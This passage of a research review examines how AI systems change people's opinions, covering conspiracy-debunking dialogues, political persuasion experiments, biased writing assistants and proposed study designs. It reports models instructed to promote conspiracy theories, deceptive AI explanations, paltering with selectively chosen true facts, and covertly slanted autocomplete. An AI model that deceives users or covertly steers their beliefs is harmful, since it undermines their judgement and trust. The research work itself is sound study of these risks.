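In the human group, 56% of spoken answers differed from the written ones, compared with 2.6% for the AI with reasons and 0.8% for the AI alone. The researchers conclude that people went along with the human group only outwardly, while those who heard the AI's reasons had actually changed their moral judgements. They suggest that this change may last beyond the conversation.

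The first half of this conclusion is well supported. The other people on the call could hear the spoken answer but presumably couldn't see the form, so writing hid the answer from the audience that mattered. In interviews, some members of this group said they had feared being judged.

The same comparison is much less informative about the AI groups. Their audience was a recorded voice and an experimenter, and the researchers still saw the answers people gave on a form. Someone who agreed with the AI aloud because they thought they were supposed to had the same reason to agree in writing. They may also have wanted the two answers to match, since they gave one straight after the other.

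A match between someone's spoken and written answers is weak evidence of a change of mind. These answers matched most often in the group that heard from the AI but was given no reasons, yet Venerina and colleagues say that these people mostly kept to their own opinions. A match can therefore mean that someone was persuaded or that they were never influenced. Evidence that the reasons changed anyone's mind has to come from comparing how much each group was influenced.

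That comparison has a problem too, because Venerina and colleagues describe conformity in two conflicting ways. They first define it as how often people agreed with the majority or the AI, but elsewhere they measure it by how close people's answers were to the control group's, counting closer answers as more conformity. The scripted answers went against the control group's, so closer answers should mean less conformity. Taken literally, the second definition would reverse the order of the three groups. The researchers also do not specify whether the scores come from the spoken or the written answers, which matters a great deal because in one group more than half of the spoken answers differ from the written ones.

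Even if the scores mean what the researchers intended, the experiment doesn't separate the source of the advice from the reasons for it. The six actors in the human majority gave answers without explaining them, and people might also have changed their written answers if the actors had given good arguments. Each person gave a rating only once, so the suggestion that the change would last is a guess.

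The interviews suggest that people feel less need to save face in front of an AI. One participant, whose AI gave no reasons, asked, "what is AI going to do to me?", and pointed out that a crowd might judge them. If that is typical, the hotel user has little reason to flatter the assistant but may still want the colleague to think the trip went well.

A better experiment would vary both the reasons and their source, with some people hearing arguments from a human and others hearing the same arguments from an AI. Participants would give their opinions a week beforehand, among questions on other topics. Afterwards, some would give their opinions to the researchers and others would give them in a survey that seemed unrelated. If the AI's reasons had changed only what people told the researchers, the seemingly unrelated survey should show little effect.

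### Tests missing from AI persuasion research

Most AI persuasion experiments use on-screen surveys, so participants have less reason to save face than they would in a group. The larger risk is that they guess the study's purpose. In the experiments with biased writing assistants and the one in which people discussed economic policy with ChatGPT, the researchers who provided the AI also asked for the opinions. None of these experiments used a separate survey from an apparently unconnected source or made people believe that a machine would detect lies. AI persuasion studies seem to leave out these two tests most often. Indirect measures also seem rare, but some newer studies measure behaviour, such as donating real money or signing a petition.

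The writing assistant experiments partly answer the sceptic, because people who didn't notice the assistant's slant could hardly have followed it to please the researchers. But the experiments didn't measure the attitudes of the writers who told interviewers they felt in control, and Wu's participants showed that people can notice something without mentioning it.

A company that trains an assistant on ratings has little immediate reason to care whether the sceptic is right, because training rewards the explanation even if the user raised their rating only out of politeness. But the difference matters to the user, who would then have spent three nights above a bar without coming to like it.

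## The view that people are learning from the AI's arguments

Suppose that a month later the hotel user tells an unconnected travel survey that they prefer lively hotels. This makes the sceptic's explanation less likely, but it doesn't mean that the user felt discomfort or inferred their preference from their own behaviour. They may have learned that the hotel has thick windows and that other people from the conference drink in its bar. It is reasonable to change one's mind after learning something new and relevant.

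Bayes' rule, the standard account of how evidence should change belief, shows how far the user might reasonably move. If H is a claim and E is the evidence, then

odds of H after E = odds of H before E × P(E | H) / P(E | not H).

Say the user thought they had a one in five chance of enjoying the lively hotel, or odds of 1 to 4. The assistant mentions the restaurants, the bar and the windows, and the user considers each of these twice as likely at a hotel they would enjoy as at one they wouldn't. If the three facts are independent, each doubles the odds, which rise to 8 to 4, or a two in three chance. Few people do this calculation, but the learning view only requires that they respond roughly to the strength of what they hear.

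On this view, an AI that argues without evidence should change few minds, and people who were persuaded should move back toward their earlier beliefs when someone rebuts the evidence. Researchers have tested both predictions, mostly with conspiracy theories.

### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

*Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) tested whether good enough evidence would change the minds of people who believe conspiracy theories. Many psychologists have thought that such people ignore evidence against their beliefs because the beliefs meet a need, such as feeling in control. Americans described a conspiracy theory they found convincing and explained why. The language model GPT-4 Turbo condensed the theory into one sentence, and each person rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. The researchers kept only participants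 who rated it at least 50.

Each person was then randomly assigned to one of two groups. In the treatment group, the model saw the person's reasons and argued against them. In the control group, it discussed an unrelated topic, such as whether dogs are better than cats. The conversations had three rounds and took about eight minutes, and everyone knew they were talking to an AI.

In the first experiment, belief fell by 16.8 points more in the treatment group than in the control group (d = 1.15), and in the second by 12.3 points more (d = 0.79). These effects are several times larger than the typical effect of a single message (d = 0.22). The d values may somewhat overstate the effects, because everyone started in the top half of the scale, which narrows the spread of ratings and makes d larger.

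In the first experiment, 27.4% of the treatment group ended up below the midpoint, compared with 2.4% of the control group, so most people still leaned towards their theory. In Science News' *Talking to a chatbot may weaken someone's belief in conspiracy theories*, the psychologist Robbie Sutton compares conspiracy theories to junk food that leaves people hungry, and argues that the needs behind them remain. He may be right about the needs, but someone whose confidence drops from 80 to 65 has still responded to what they read.

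In 2026 the journal Science published a notice about errors in the paper, summarised in Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*. The researchers had applied their screening rules inconsistently, and a coding error had added stray rows to the public data. Costello, Pennycook and Rand released corrected data that September. The main analyses now include 2,044 people instead of the 2,190 reported in the paper, and the average reduction is still about 20%. In Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*, the political scientist Brendan Nyhan said that he and his students had reproduced the results in two independent experiments. The figures in earlier paragraphs come from the original paper, so their exact values may change slightly.

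### Whether the facts did the work

A professional fact-checker examined 128 of the model's claims and rated 127 true and one misleading. The people who changed their minds were therefore mostly reading accurate information, but the fact-check doesn't show that this information changed their minds.

About 1% of participants had named a conspiracy that really happened, such as MK Ultra, the CIA's mind-control experiments. On average, these participants didn't lose confidence in it, and their change in belief differed significantly from everyone else's. If people gave way to whatever the AI argued, their confidence should have fallen too. But there were so few of them that the effect on their beliefs could have been anything from a 39-point fall to a 52-point rise. The model may also have argued less forcefully against a claim that its information supported.

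*Just the facts* describes a better test, with 1,297 people and eight versions of the conversation. The model still reduced belief when people knew that it aimed to change their minds, when the researchers asked them to debate it, and when it offered facts without otherwise trying to persuade. The only version that had no effect was the one in which the model tried to persuade people without presenting counterevidence.

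That result is also some evidence against the sceptic's view that participants lowered their ratings to be helpful. People who faced an AI that argued without evidence could guess the purpose of the study as easily as anyone else, so they should have lowered their ratings too.

The source seems to matter less than the content. *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs* reports a further experiment with 955 people, in which the conversations reduced belief in conspiracy theories even when people thought the AI was human. In the 2024 study, people who trusted AI more did change their minds more, but this is consistent with learning, since people who are learning from a source should give it more weight when they trust it.

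People may also learn from a chatbot that has few facts to offer. According to New Atlas' *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories*, researchers used a similar chatbot shortly after the attempt on Donald Trump's life in July 2024 and the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. Even the investigators knew little then, but the chatbot could still counter new conspiracy theories about both events. It gave the available evidence, asked people to examine their reasoning, and admitted when nobody knew enough to draw a conclusion. Some of those who changed their minds may have learned mainly that their own theory had little support.

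### Persuasion by volume

Conspiracy theories are claims about what happened, so facts should bear on them directly. Political opinions also depend on values, but facts seem to matter a great deal to them too. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues ran three experiments with 76,977 UK adults. Nineteen language models argued for positions on 707 political issues, in conversations that averaged nine minutes. People rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after, and the researchers compared them with a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

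Some people instead read a 200-word message that a model had written. Conversation was more persuasive than reading, by 2.94 points (41%) for GPT-4o and 3.60 points (52%) for GPT-4.5. These figures imply that reading moved people about 7 points and conversation about 10, so reading alone could produce roughly two-thirds of the effect. The rest may come from taking part in a conversation, but a nine-minute conversation can also include many more claims than a 200-word message.

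To find out what made the models persuasive, the researchers assigned each conversation one of eight strategies. Telling the model to focus on facts and evidence worked best, moving people 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for telling it only to be as persuasive as possible. Appealing to people's moral values and "deep canvassing", a technique that political campaigners use in long doorstep conversations, both did worse than that basic instruction. Tailoring the arguments to the individual added less than half a point on average.

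Hackenburg and colleagues then counted the checkable claims. Each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion, and the number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation between the experimental conditions. We would expect this if people were learning, since more evidence should change more minds. But the researchers varied the instructions and training, and did not directly vary the number of claims. People may also have been persuaded because a model that produces 25 facts in a few minutes seems well informed.

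The learning view is harder to defend because the conditions that persuaded people most tended to produce the least accurate claims. Overall, 81% of the claims were accurate. When the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under the other strategies. In the combination of conditions that the researchers estimated to be the most persuasive, a model made about 22 claims per conversation, and nearly 30% were inaccurate.

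Selecting AI replies for persuasiveness can make them less accurate, even when nobody asks for falsehoods. In one experiment, researchers trained a second model to predict how much a reply would change someone's opinion, then used it to choose the best of at least 12 possible replies. Across two open-source models, this raised persuasion by 2.3 points and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points. Training on ratings similarly favours whatever explanations people approve of.

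The falsehoods themselves don't seem to have caused the extra persuasion. When the researchers told one model to use made-up information, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. Inaccuracy looks more like a by-product of producing many claims quickly. This gives the learning view some support, because people were not especially drawn to false claims. But if they were discounting false claims, they didn't do it well enough to stop persuasion from rising as accuracy fell.

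### Arguments people give themselves

People can also think up new arguments themselves. In 1954, Irving Janis and Bert King had students give talks in favour of a position while other students listened. The speakers tended to change their opinions more than the listeners did. Janis and King proposed that someone who has to make a case looks for reasons in its favour and temporarily forgets the reasons against it. Janis later called this "biased scanning".

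This view could explain the result of the 39-laboratory replication without any dissonance. A student with five minutes to argue for higher tuition fees might think of smaller classes and a better library, and would have little reason to think about debt. When asked for a rating, the student would still have the arguments for the rise fresh in mind. Students who had to write the essay would think of much the same arguments as those who could refuse, which would explain why having a choice made no difference. Students who wrote about something else would have no new arguments, and their attitudes did change less.

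Biased scanning explains less well why people paid $1 to praise a dull task liked it more than people paid $20, since both groups had to say the same thing, though the $1 group may have put more thought into it. It also can't fully explain the choice blindness experiments, where people who only read out a false answer still moved towards it. Researchers could test the idea by counting the arguments in each tuition essay. If students were persuading themselves, those who gave more or better arguments should have changed their attitudes more.

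Whether this counts as learning is debatable. The student's points about classes and libraries may be sound, but the student looked for points on just one side because the experimenter had chosen that side. An assistant does something similar if it books the lively hotel and then asks the user what they enjoy about such places. When an assistant also supplies the words, the user reads a reason instead of finding one, and studies of biased writing assistants show that attitudes can still change.

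### When the claims are false

The main objection to the learning view is that being misinformed feels like learning, because people who accept a false claim have the same experience of hearing something new and seeing why it matters. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) compared learning with being misinformed in four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each person named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and a model was randomly assigned to argue for or against it. A fact-check classed 91% of these theories as false.

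In the first experiment, which used a version of GPT-4o without its safety training, belief in a conspiracy theory fell by 12.1 points when the model argued against it and rose by 13.6 when the model argued for it. The ordinary version of GPT-4o promoted conspiracies just as readily, and the effects in the two directions were again about equal. In both experiments, people rated the model that promoted the conspiracy as more informative than the one that argued against it, and its arguments as stronger. They rated the two models as about equally unbiased.

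The higher ratings may not be a general pattern. When the researchers pooled all four experiments and excluded conversations in which the model didn't follow its instructions, they reported slightly better ratings for the model that argued against the conspiracy. Neither result suggests that people could reliably tell whether they were being informed or misled.

Several results do support the learning view. After the first experiment, people had another conversation that corrected the false claims they had heard, and their belief in the conspiracy theory fell 19.2 points, to below where it had started. If they had adopted the theory to meet a psychological need, they should have been harder to bring back. Very large changes were also more common in the direction of the truth. When the model argued against the theory, 16% of people moved at least 40 points, compared with 7% when it argued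 for it.

In the fourth experiment, people also wrote social media posts about their theory and said how likely they would be to share them. When the AI argued against the conspiracy, the share of people willing to post in its favour fell by 24 percentage points. When Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4 argued for it, that share rose by less than 9 points, although these models changed private belief by similar amounts in both directions. People may have held their new conspiracy beliefs less firmly, or cared more about their reputations than about consistency.

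When the researchers told GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments, the share of its claims for conspiracies that were plainly false dropped from 23% to 6%, but it could still persuade people. In about 15% of conversations it didn't argue for the conspiracy, and belief fell. When it did argue for the conspiracy, it had 64% of the effect it had without the instruction. A model can mislead with true statements by picking out suspicious details and leaving out the context that explains them, which psychologists call paltering. Without the instruction to be accurate, the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims still raised belief in conspiracies by about 11 points.

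### Explanations, detail and tone

The arguments in these experiments filled whole conversations, but a one-sentence explanation can be enough to mislead people. Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI*, had 1,192 people rate how true 20 news headlines or trivia statements were. After each rating, an AI gave its verdict, and people could revise their answer. Whether they saw only the verdict or also a reason for it was random. About half of the feedback was deceptive.

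One false headline said that the health organisation Planned Parenthood was holding an "Abort-a-Palooza", and the deceptive explanation supported it with details of a nationwide bus tour. Explanations like this made people believe false headlines more than a bare verdict of "true" did, and deceptive explanations were more persuasive than honest ones. Honest feedback may have had less effect partly because it more often agreed with what people already thought. The researchers had also selected the explanations for quality, so the results show the effect of well-made deception and may not hold for typical wrong answers.

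People who did well on a test of reflective thinking were not reliably better at resisting deceptive explanations, and neither were people who distrusted AI. But the explanations were less convincing when the verdict didn't follow from the reason given. This makes sense, because readers can tell from the explanation itself whether the verdict follows, but have to look elsewhere to check whether the reason is true.

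Even the researchers seem to have got one of their facts wrong. They classed "The black box in a plane is black" as true, and an explanation that the box is bright orange so that people can find it after a crash as deceptive. Flight recorders are bright orange. The researchers had all checked the explanations independently, after instruction from a professional fact-checker, so an ordinary user with a few seconds to spare is unlikely to do better.

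When people can't check a claim, they may judge it by how it is presented. Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, varied how detailed an AI's answers were and how confident they sounded. The more detailed answers contained more facts, statistics and citations. Less confident answers used words like "might", and more confident ones used words like "clearly". The 304 participants rated factual claims and matters of opinion from 0 to 100 before and after seeing the AI's answer. They couldn't choose 50, so they had to take a side.

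Detailed answers with a moderately confident tone changed beliefs the most. Very confident answers also moved people's ratings but were less likely to make them switch sides. Some people moved away from the AI's position, often because they had misunderstood which side it supported. This was more common when the AI sounded unsure.

Responding to detail is reasonable if the details are true, since an answer with sources gives the reader more information to judge it by. Tone can also be a useful guide when speakers sound more confident about things they know well. But Wu and colleagues chose the tone to suit the experiment, so it did not reflect the strength of the evidence. A developer could likewise train an assistant to sound moderately confident about everything, and users would respond to its tone even though it was unrelated to how well supported each answer was.

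### What the learner can't see

If the assistant made up the claim about thick windows, the hotel user hasn't learned anything about the hotel, however sensibly they reasoned from it. On the learning view, then, whether a change in attitude is legitimate must depend partly on whether the AI's claims are true, and not just on what happens in the learner's mind.

The claims also have to be a fair selection of the facts. In the earlier calculation, the user treated the restaurants, the bar and the windows as if the assistant had reported whatever it found. Suppose instead that it would have given three attractive facts about any hotel it booked. The user was then certain to hear three good points whether or not they would enjoy the place, so P(E | H) and P(E | not H) are equal, and the odds should stay at 1 to 4. A user who doesn't know this will put their chance of enjoying the hotel at two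 in three when it should still be one in five, even though everything they heard was true.

To correct for this, the user would need to know how the assistant decides what to mention, and the explanation itself doesn't reveal that. They could ask for the drawbacks or read some reviews, but if they delegated the booking to save time, they may do neither. (Whether a one-sided selection is also manipulation depends on more than its effect on the user's reasoning.)

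Hackenburg and colleagues' results suggest that the problem gets worse as the number of claims grows. A user can look up one fact about a hotel, but is unlikely to check 25 claims about immigration during a nine-minute conversation. The hotel user will also find out about the windows on the first night, while someone who has changed their mind about immigration, or about who shot Charlie Kirk, may never get such a clear test.

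## Does acting with an AI change minds more than reading its arguments?

If people change their minds because an AI's arguments convince them, those who only read the arguments should change about as much as those who also act on them. Dissonance theory and self-perception theory both predict that acting adds to the change, the first because people justify what they have done and the second because they infer their attitudes from it. The sceptic expects acting to affect what people tell researchers, regardless of what they really think.

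Writing with an AI is a good way to test this. The students in the 39-laboratory replication changed their attitudes after arguing for higher fees, but they had to think of the arguments themselves. With a writing assistant, researchers can control which arguments the writer sees and show people the same arguments in another form.

### Writing with an opinionated assistant

*Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) reports an early experiment in which 1,506 people in the United States replied to a mock Reddit post about whether social media is good for society. One group wrote alone. The others wrote with a GPT-3 assistant that the researchers had instructed to argue either that social media is good or that it is bad. When a writer paused for about a second and a half, the assistant suggested a continuation, which the writer could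 accept word by word. The researchers repeated the hidden instruction just before the writer's latest sentence, because the model otherwise tended to adopt the writer's position when it conflicted with the instruction.

Writers whose assistant favoured social media were about twice as likely as the control group to argue that it is good, and writers whose assistant was critical were about twice as likely to argue that it is bad. In a later survey, 45% of those with the favourable assistant said that social media is good for society, compared with 35% of the control group (d = 0.22). The critical assistant moved people about as far the other way (d = 0.19). A typical persuasive message has about the same effect, although nobody had openly tried to persuade these writers.

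People wrote 63% of their sentences without accepting any suggested words and took only 11.5% entirely from the assistant, so most didn't simply let it write for them. Convenience played some part, because the posts of people who finished in under 160 seconds leaned furthest towards the assistant's view. But those of people who spent four to six minutes leaned that way too.

Jakesch and colleagues asked people only after the task what they had believed before it, because asking beforehand might have made them feel committed to their answers. Even these recollections had shifted towards the assistant's position, by 0.14 standard deviations. That fits self-perception, since people who infer an attitude from what they have just written may assume they have always held it. It also fits the sceptic's view, because people who want to look consistent would give the same answer.

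The researchers doubted that new information was the whole explanation, because the posts favoured the assistant's view from the first sentence. If its arguments were winning people over, they would expect the posts to shift gradually. However, the posts contained some of the assistant's words, so a steady slant in the text is little evidence of when the writers' opinions changed. The experiment also had no group that read the arguments without using the assistant.

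### The same arguments as a list

Sterling Williams-Ceci of Cornell University, working with Jakesch and others, compared writing with an AI to reading its arguments in the first of the two experiments in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*. According to Dolan (2026), in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*, 1,485 people wrote a short essay about standardised testing in education. Some wrote alone, and some had a GPT-3.5 assistant whose suggestions of about 24 words favoured testing. Others read a list of the AI's arguments and then wrote without the assistant.

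On a five-point scale, people who used the assistant ended up nearly half a point closer to its position than people who wrote alone. The assistant also shifted attitudes more than the list did. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues* concludes that the assistant influences people partly by leading them to put biased views into their own writing. Another preprint of the same research, *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues*, claims only that the information in the suggestions does not fully explain their influence.

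The more cautious wording is better supported because the people who read the list also wrote an essay. The experiment therefore compares two ways of giving arguments to people who are about to write, rather than comparing writing with reading. It does rule out the simplest version of the learning view, in which only the content of the arguments matters and people get as much from a list as from an assistant.

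A list also differs from an assistant in ways unrelated to acting. People can skim a list, but a suggestion that finishes their sentence is hard to ignore. It appears when they are looking for something to say and is relevant to the point they are making. They also read the list before they begin writing, while some suggestions appear shortly before the survey. For any of these reasons, people might have learned more from the assistant than from the same arguments in a list. The UK experiments that compared conversations with written messages raise a similar doubt.

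A cleaner comparison would have one person write with the assistant and another watch a recording of that session without writing anything. Researchers could keep the watchers' attention by asking whether they agree with each suggestion. If the watchers' attitudes moved as far as the writers', writing would have added nothing to the effect.

The effect of an AI's suggestion on someone's opinion may depend on what they do with it. Bhat and colleagues found that writers accepted only ideas they agreed with, but the assistant's suggestions had already determined which ideas they considered. The researchers connect this with findings on self-persuasion that people are influenced most by their own arguments, especially if they feel in control. A writer who takes up a suggestion and adds an example is partly reading an argument and partly making one. Bhat and colleagues say their study can't strictly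 show what changed the writers' opinions.

### People who accepted nothing

About 30% of people with an assistant in the testing experiment did not accept a single word from it, yet their attitudes shifted too. Williams-Ceci told Dolan that seeing the suggestions may be enough to shift attitudes, even for people who resist using them.

This is hard to explain with any theory in which people change their minds because they accept the suggestions. Someone who keeps rejecting sentences that favour testing has done nothing that needs justifying, so they should feel no dissonance. On Bem's account, they should, if anything, infer from their rejections that they oppose testing.

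But people who accepted none of the assistant's suggestions still wrote an essay, and the assistant may have influenced it. A writer might reject a suggested sentence about fairness in college admissions, write their own paragraph about fairness, and later infer from that paragraph that they partly agree with testing. If independent judges found that these people's essays were no more favourable to testing than the control group's, inference from the essay could not explain the shift.

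People chose whether to accept the assistant's suggestions, so those who accepted none may differ from everyone else. Jakesch and colleagues found that people who disagreed with the assistant accepted fewer of its suggestions. If the same was true here, those who accepted none probably started further from the assistant's position than the control group did. This difference would make a shift towards the assistant harder to detect, so it is unlikely to have created a false appearance of one.

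The second experiment is better evidence that individual people changed their opinions, because the researchers had measured those opinions weeks beforehand. In it, 1,097 people wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking, some with an assistant that ran on GPT-4 and others alone. People who had the assistant moved from their earlier opinions towards its position, while people who wrote alone did not.

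Feeling that a text is one's own may also matter. *Who Owns the Text?* (2026) reports that people felt less ownership of writing they had done with an AI, though the study compared AI-assisted cover letters with emails that people wrote alone, so the kind of text may explain part of the difference. Suggestions in people's own style restored some of that ownership. If people infer their attitudes from what they write, an assistant that imitates their style should change those attitudes more, because the text looks like better evidence of what they think. If they instead learn from the arguments, imitating their style should make little difference as long as the arguments stay the same.

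### Why warnings failed

In the death penalty essays, a typical suggestion completed the opening "In my view" with a claim that the penalty violates the Eighth Amendment's ban on cruel and unusual punishment. A reader could easily take this for a fair point and not notice that all the other suggestions were on the same side. Roughly three-quarters of people with an assistant called its suggestions "reasonable and balanced", according to Science News, and most denied that it had influenced them.

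In the second experiment, the researchers warned some people about the assistant's bias before they started writing and told others straight after they finished. Neither reduced the shift, although the researchers had expected people to resist the assistant once they knew it was biased. "We told people before, and after, to be careful," said Mor Naaman, who worked on both experiments, in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write*.

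Most of the views predict that a warning should help. People who weigh evidence sensibly should give less weight to points from a source that presents only one side. People who infer their attitudes from their essays should trust an essay less once they know that a biased assistant helped with it, just as an observer would discount praise from someone paid $20. The warning also gives people who feel uncomfortable about what they wrote an excuse for having written it.

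The result fits better with biased scanning, the idea that people who make a case temporarily forget the reasons against it. Knowing that the assistant suggested only one side's arguments doesn't bring the other side's to mind. When writers take the survey, they still remember the points they have just been working on and have to make an effort to think of others. If this is right, a warning that lists the strongest missing arguments should work where a plain warning failed.

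The warnings may also have failed because people who thought the suggestions were balanced assumed that the warning was wrong, or that it applied only to less careful readers. A warning did reduce persuasion in the experiment where people discussed economic policy with ChatGPT. But those people were told that the model favoured the opposing political party, which gave them a stronger reason to distrust it, and ChatGPT was arguing with them openly instead of helping them write.

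The failed warnings are also some evidence against demand effects, in which people adjust their answers to suit the researchers. Telling people about the bias hints at what the study is about, so it should have changed the results if they were doing this. Perhaps some people then answered more helpfully while others resisted, and the two reactions cancelled out. In the earlier study, only about 14% of people guessed that the researchers might be interested in the assistant's effect on opinions. If only these people had changed their answers, each would have had to move about 1.6 standard deviations to produce the average effect of 0.22. The researchers had also left a gap between the writing and the main question, and Williams-Ceci's team put theirs among questions on unrelated topics.

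Williams-Ceci says that the experiments were not designed to show which mechanism caused the shift in attitudes, and names dissonance, self-perception and biased scanning as candidates. The experiments make it unlikely that demand effects explain the whole shift. They don't show that writing changed people's attitudes more than paying equally close attention to the same arguments would have.

### Getting people to act

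Other experiments tested whether an AI can get people to act. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, 14,779 UK adults talked with a model for about seven minutes. With most of them, the model argued for a real petition, such as one to protect trees or limit facial recognition, without revealing that it was trying to persuade them. A control group discussed something neutral, such as recycling. People could then sign the petition on a separate website with their name and email address.

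The conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first study and 19.7 in the second. They changed attitudes much less. In the second study, support for the petition rose by 0.15 standard deviations. One reason for the difference is that attitudes changed mainly among people who had not supported the cause, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already supported it.

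The researchers also found no sign that the conversations that changed attitudes most produced the most signatures. The correlation between the two was 0.05 across the 15 combinations of model and instructions in the first study and 0.18 across eight persuasion strategies in the second. People's reports of how much they had learned correlated strongly with the change in attitudes (r = 0.87 in the first study) but not with the signatures (r = −0.15).

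These correlations are imprecise because they rest on only eight strategies. An observed correlation of 0.18 is compatible with a true one from about −0.6 to 0.8. The strategies also raised signing rates by similar amounts, from 16.2 to 23.7 percentage points, which makes a correlation harder to find.

The results matter for predicting behaviour from attitude surveys, but they don't show whether acting changes attitudes. People rated their support for the petition again before they had the chance to sign it, so signing can't have affected the rating. Researchers could test the effect of signing by randomly letting some people sign before the second rating and others only after it. They would have to compare everyone who could sign early with everyone who couldn't, because people who choose to sign already support the cause more.

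One comparison in the second study bears on whether commitment changes minds. A strategy called "commitment escalation" led people through increasingly specific promises, from shared values to a pledge to act. If stating a commitment changes attitudes, this strategy should have been good at changing them. It raised the share of people who signed by 20.6 percentage points, against 16.2 for a strategy based on facts about the issue, but the facts changed attitudes more. This favours the learning view. However, the two kinds of conversation gave people different amounts of information, so the comparison doesn't show what a promise adds when the arguments are the same.

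### Repeated judgements

People who use an AI every day may respond to it hundreds of times, often without hearing an argument. Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, tested how this affects people's own judgements. Participants saw 12 faces for half a second and judged whether they were more sad or more happy on average. Exactly half of the sets were more sad. The researchers had trained an AI on answers from earlier participants, who chose "sad" 53% of the time. The AI exaggerated this slight bias, choosing "sad" 65% of the time.

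In each of 300 trials, new participants gave their own answer, saw the AI's answer, and could then change theirs. They chose "sad" 49.9% of the time before interacting with the AI and 61.4% of the time in the last block of trials. The second figure counts only the answers they gave before seeing the AI's answer for each face, so they were not copying it. Another group did the same task with answers from other people, and their judgements did not drift.

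People's beliefs about the source also mattered. When the researchers described the AI as another person, the share of "sad" answers rose to only 55.3%. When they described other people's answers as coming from an AI, the share rose to 54.6%, although the same answers had no such effect when participants knew they came from people.

Participants changed their answer in about a third of the trials where the AI disagreed with them. A supporter of Bem could argue that, after siding with the AI so often, people concluded that they really saw the faces as sad. A second task makes that explanation less likely. People estimated what percentage of moving dots were going right, then decided how much weight to give an algorithm's estimate before seeing it, so they had no specific answer to agree with. One algorithm overstated the percentage by about 25 points on average. In a follow-up, 50 people used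 only this algorithm, and their own estimates became about 5 points too high.

Learning from feedback explains this more simply, particularly since people who used an accurate algorithm became more accurate. But participants thought the accurate algorithm had influenced them more than the biased one, when the two had influenced them equally.

In both tasks, people kept seeing the AI's answers between their own, so the results don't show how much bias would remain once they stopped seeing them. A third experiment measured judgements after the AI's output was gone. One hundred people looked at photographs of six people of different races and genders and picked the one most likely to be a financial manager. At first, they chose the White man 32% of the time. Some then viewed pictures of financial managers made by the image generator Stable Diffusion, 85% of which showed White men. Afterwards,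 this group chose White men more often, while people who had viewed abstract patterns did not.

The people in this experiment only looked at pictures, so an AI can change people's later judgements without getting them to act. However, all three experiments concern what people believe is true or likely, not what they like or want. The hotel user might learn from an assistant that most conference-goers stay somewhere lively and still not want to stay somewhere lively themselves.

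### The missing experiment

None of these studies had an AI carry out the same action and give the same reasons while varying both whether the user had a choice and whether the reasons came before or after the action. The test proposed earlier for dissonance varied choice, but not the order. To test all four views, researchers could recruit people who had said, weeks earlier and among other questions, that they preferred quiet hotels. Each person would have a voucher for one night. In the four main groups, the assistant would choose the same lively hotel and give the same explanation, with two things left to chance:

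- The assistant either asks the user to confirm the booking or makes it without asking.
- It gives its explanation either just before the booking or just after it.

Three more groups would help interpret the results. One would read the explanation without a booking, one would get the booking without an explanation, and one would get neither until the study was over. Everyone would rate lively hotels before staying in one, so enjoying the trip could not affect their ratings. Half would give their ratings to the researchers and half to a travel survey that seemed unrelated.

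| View | Booking and explanation, compared with explanation alone | User confirms, compared with assistant booking unasked | Explanation after the booking, compared with before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dissonance | More change | More change | More change |
| Self-perception | More change if the user confirms | More change | More change if the user confirms |
| Only the report changes | More change, but only in answers to the researchers | More change, but only in answers to the researchers | Little difference |
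| Learning | No difference | No difference | No difference |

Under dissonance theory, the order matters because a good reason given beforehand makes the booking easier to justify, leaving the user less discomfort to relieve. Under self-perception theory, it matters because a user who confirms before hearing any reasons has little except their own taste to explain the decision. The two theories make similar predictions in the table, but dissonance should mainly affect people who strongly prefer quiet, while self-perception should mainly affect people who have hardly thought about it. The researchers would therefore need to measure how strong each person's preference is at the start and say in advance how they would use that measurement.

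Some users would refuse the lively hotel, and the analysis would have to include them, as in the earlier test. A cheaper choice, such as a lunch or a film, would reduce both refusals and cost.

If confirming the booking had an effect of about d = 0.2, the size of the shift in Jakesch and colleagues' study, the experiment would need about 780 people across the four main groups for an 80% chance of detecting it. Testing whether the order matters more when the user confirms would take about four times as many people, or 3,100, if that difference were also 0.2. That is a large experiment for psychology, but much smaller than the petition experiments.

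## Does the change last?

The proposed hotel experiment would measure people's attitudes before they checked in. But the user may not go to another conference for a year, and what they book then will depend on how much of their new liking for lively hotels is left. Researchers can express the amount left as retention, which is the effect at follow-up divided by the immediate effect, both measured against a control group. If users rate lively hotels 10 points higher than the control group does just after reading the assistant's explanation, and 4 points higher a month later, retention is 4/10, or 40%.

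This 40% retention figure doesn't show which group's ratings changed. The control group may have stayed at 46 while the assistant's group fell from 56 to 50, which would mean that users lost most of their new liking. Retention would also be 40% if the assistant's group stayed at 56 while the control group rose from 46 to 52, but then users would have kept all of their new liking.

### What can distort the figure

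Some people never answer the second survey. If they are the users who resented the lively hotel, the change will look more durable than it was. Researchers can recalculate the immediate effect using only the people who came back, so that the immediate and later effects are measured in the same people. This doesn't help if different kinds of people dropped out of the two groups.

Asking the same question twice also makes the answers harder to interpret, because people may remember a rating they gave a few minutes earlier and repeat it. After a month, they have probably forgotten the number and have to think again.

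Researchers also tend to recruit people with extreme ratings, because those people have the most room to change. Some of them gave an extreme rating only by chance and will give a milder one next time, whatever happens in between. Statisticians call this regression to the mean.

### When the control group moves

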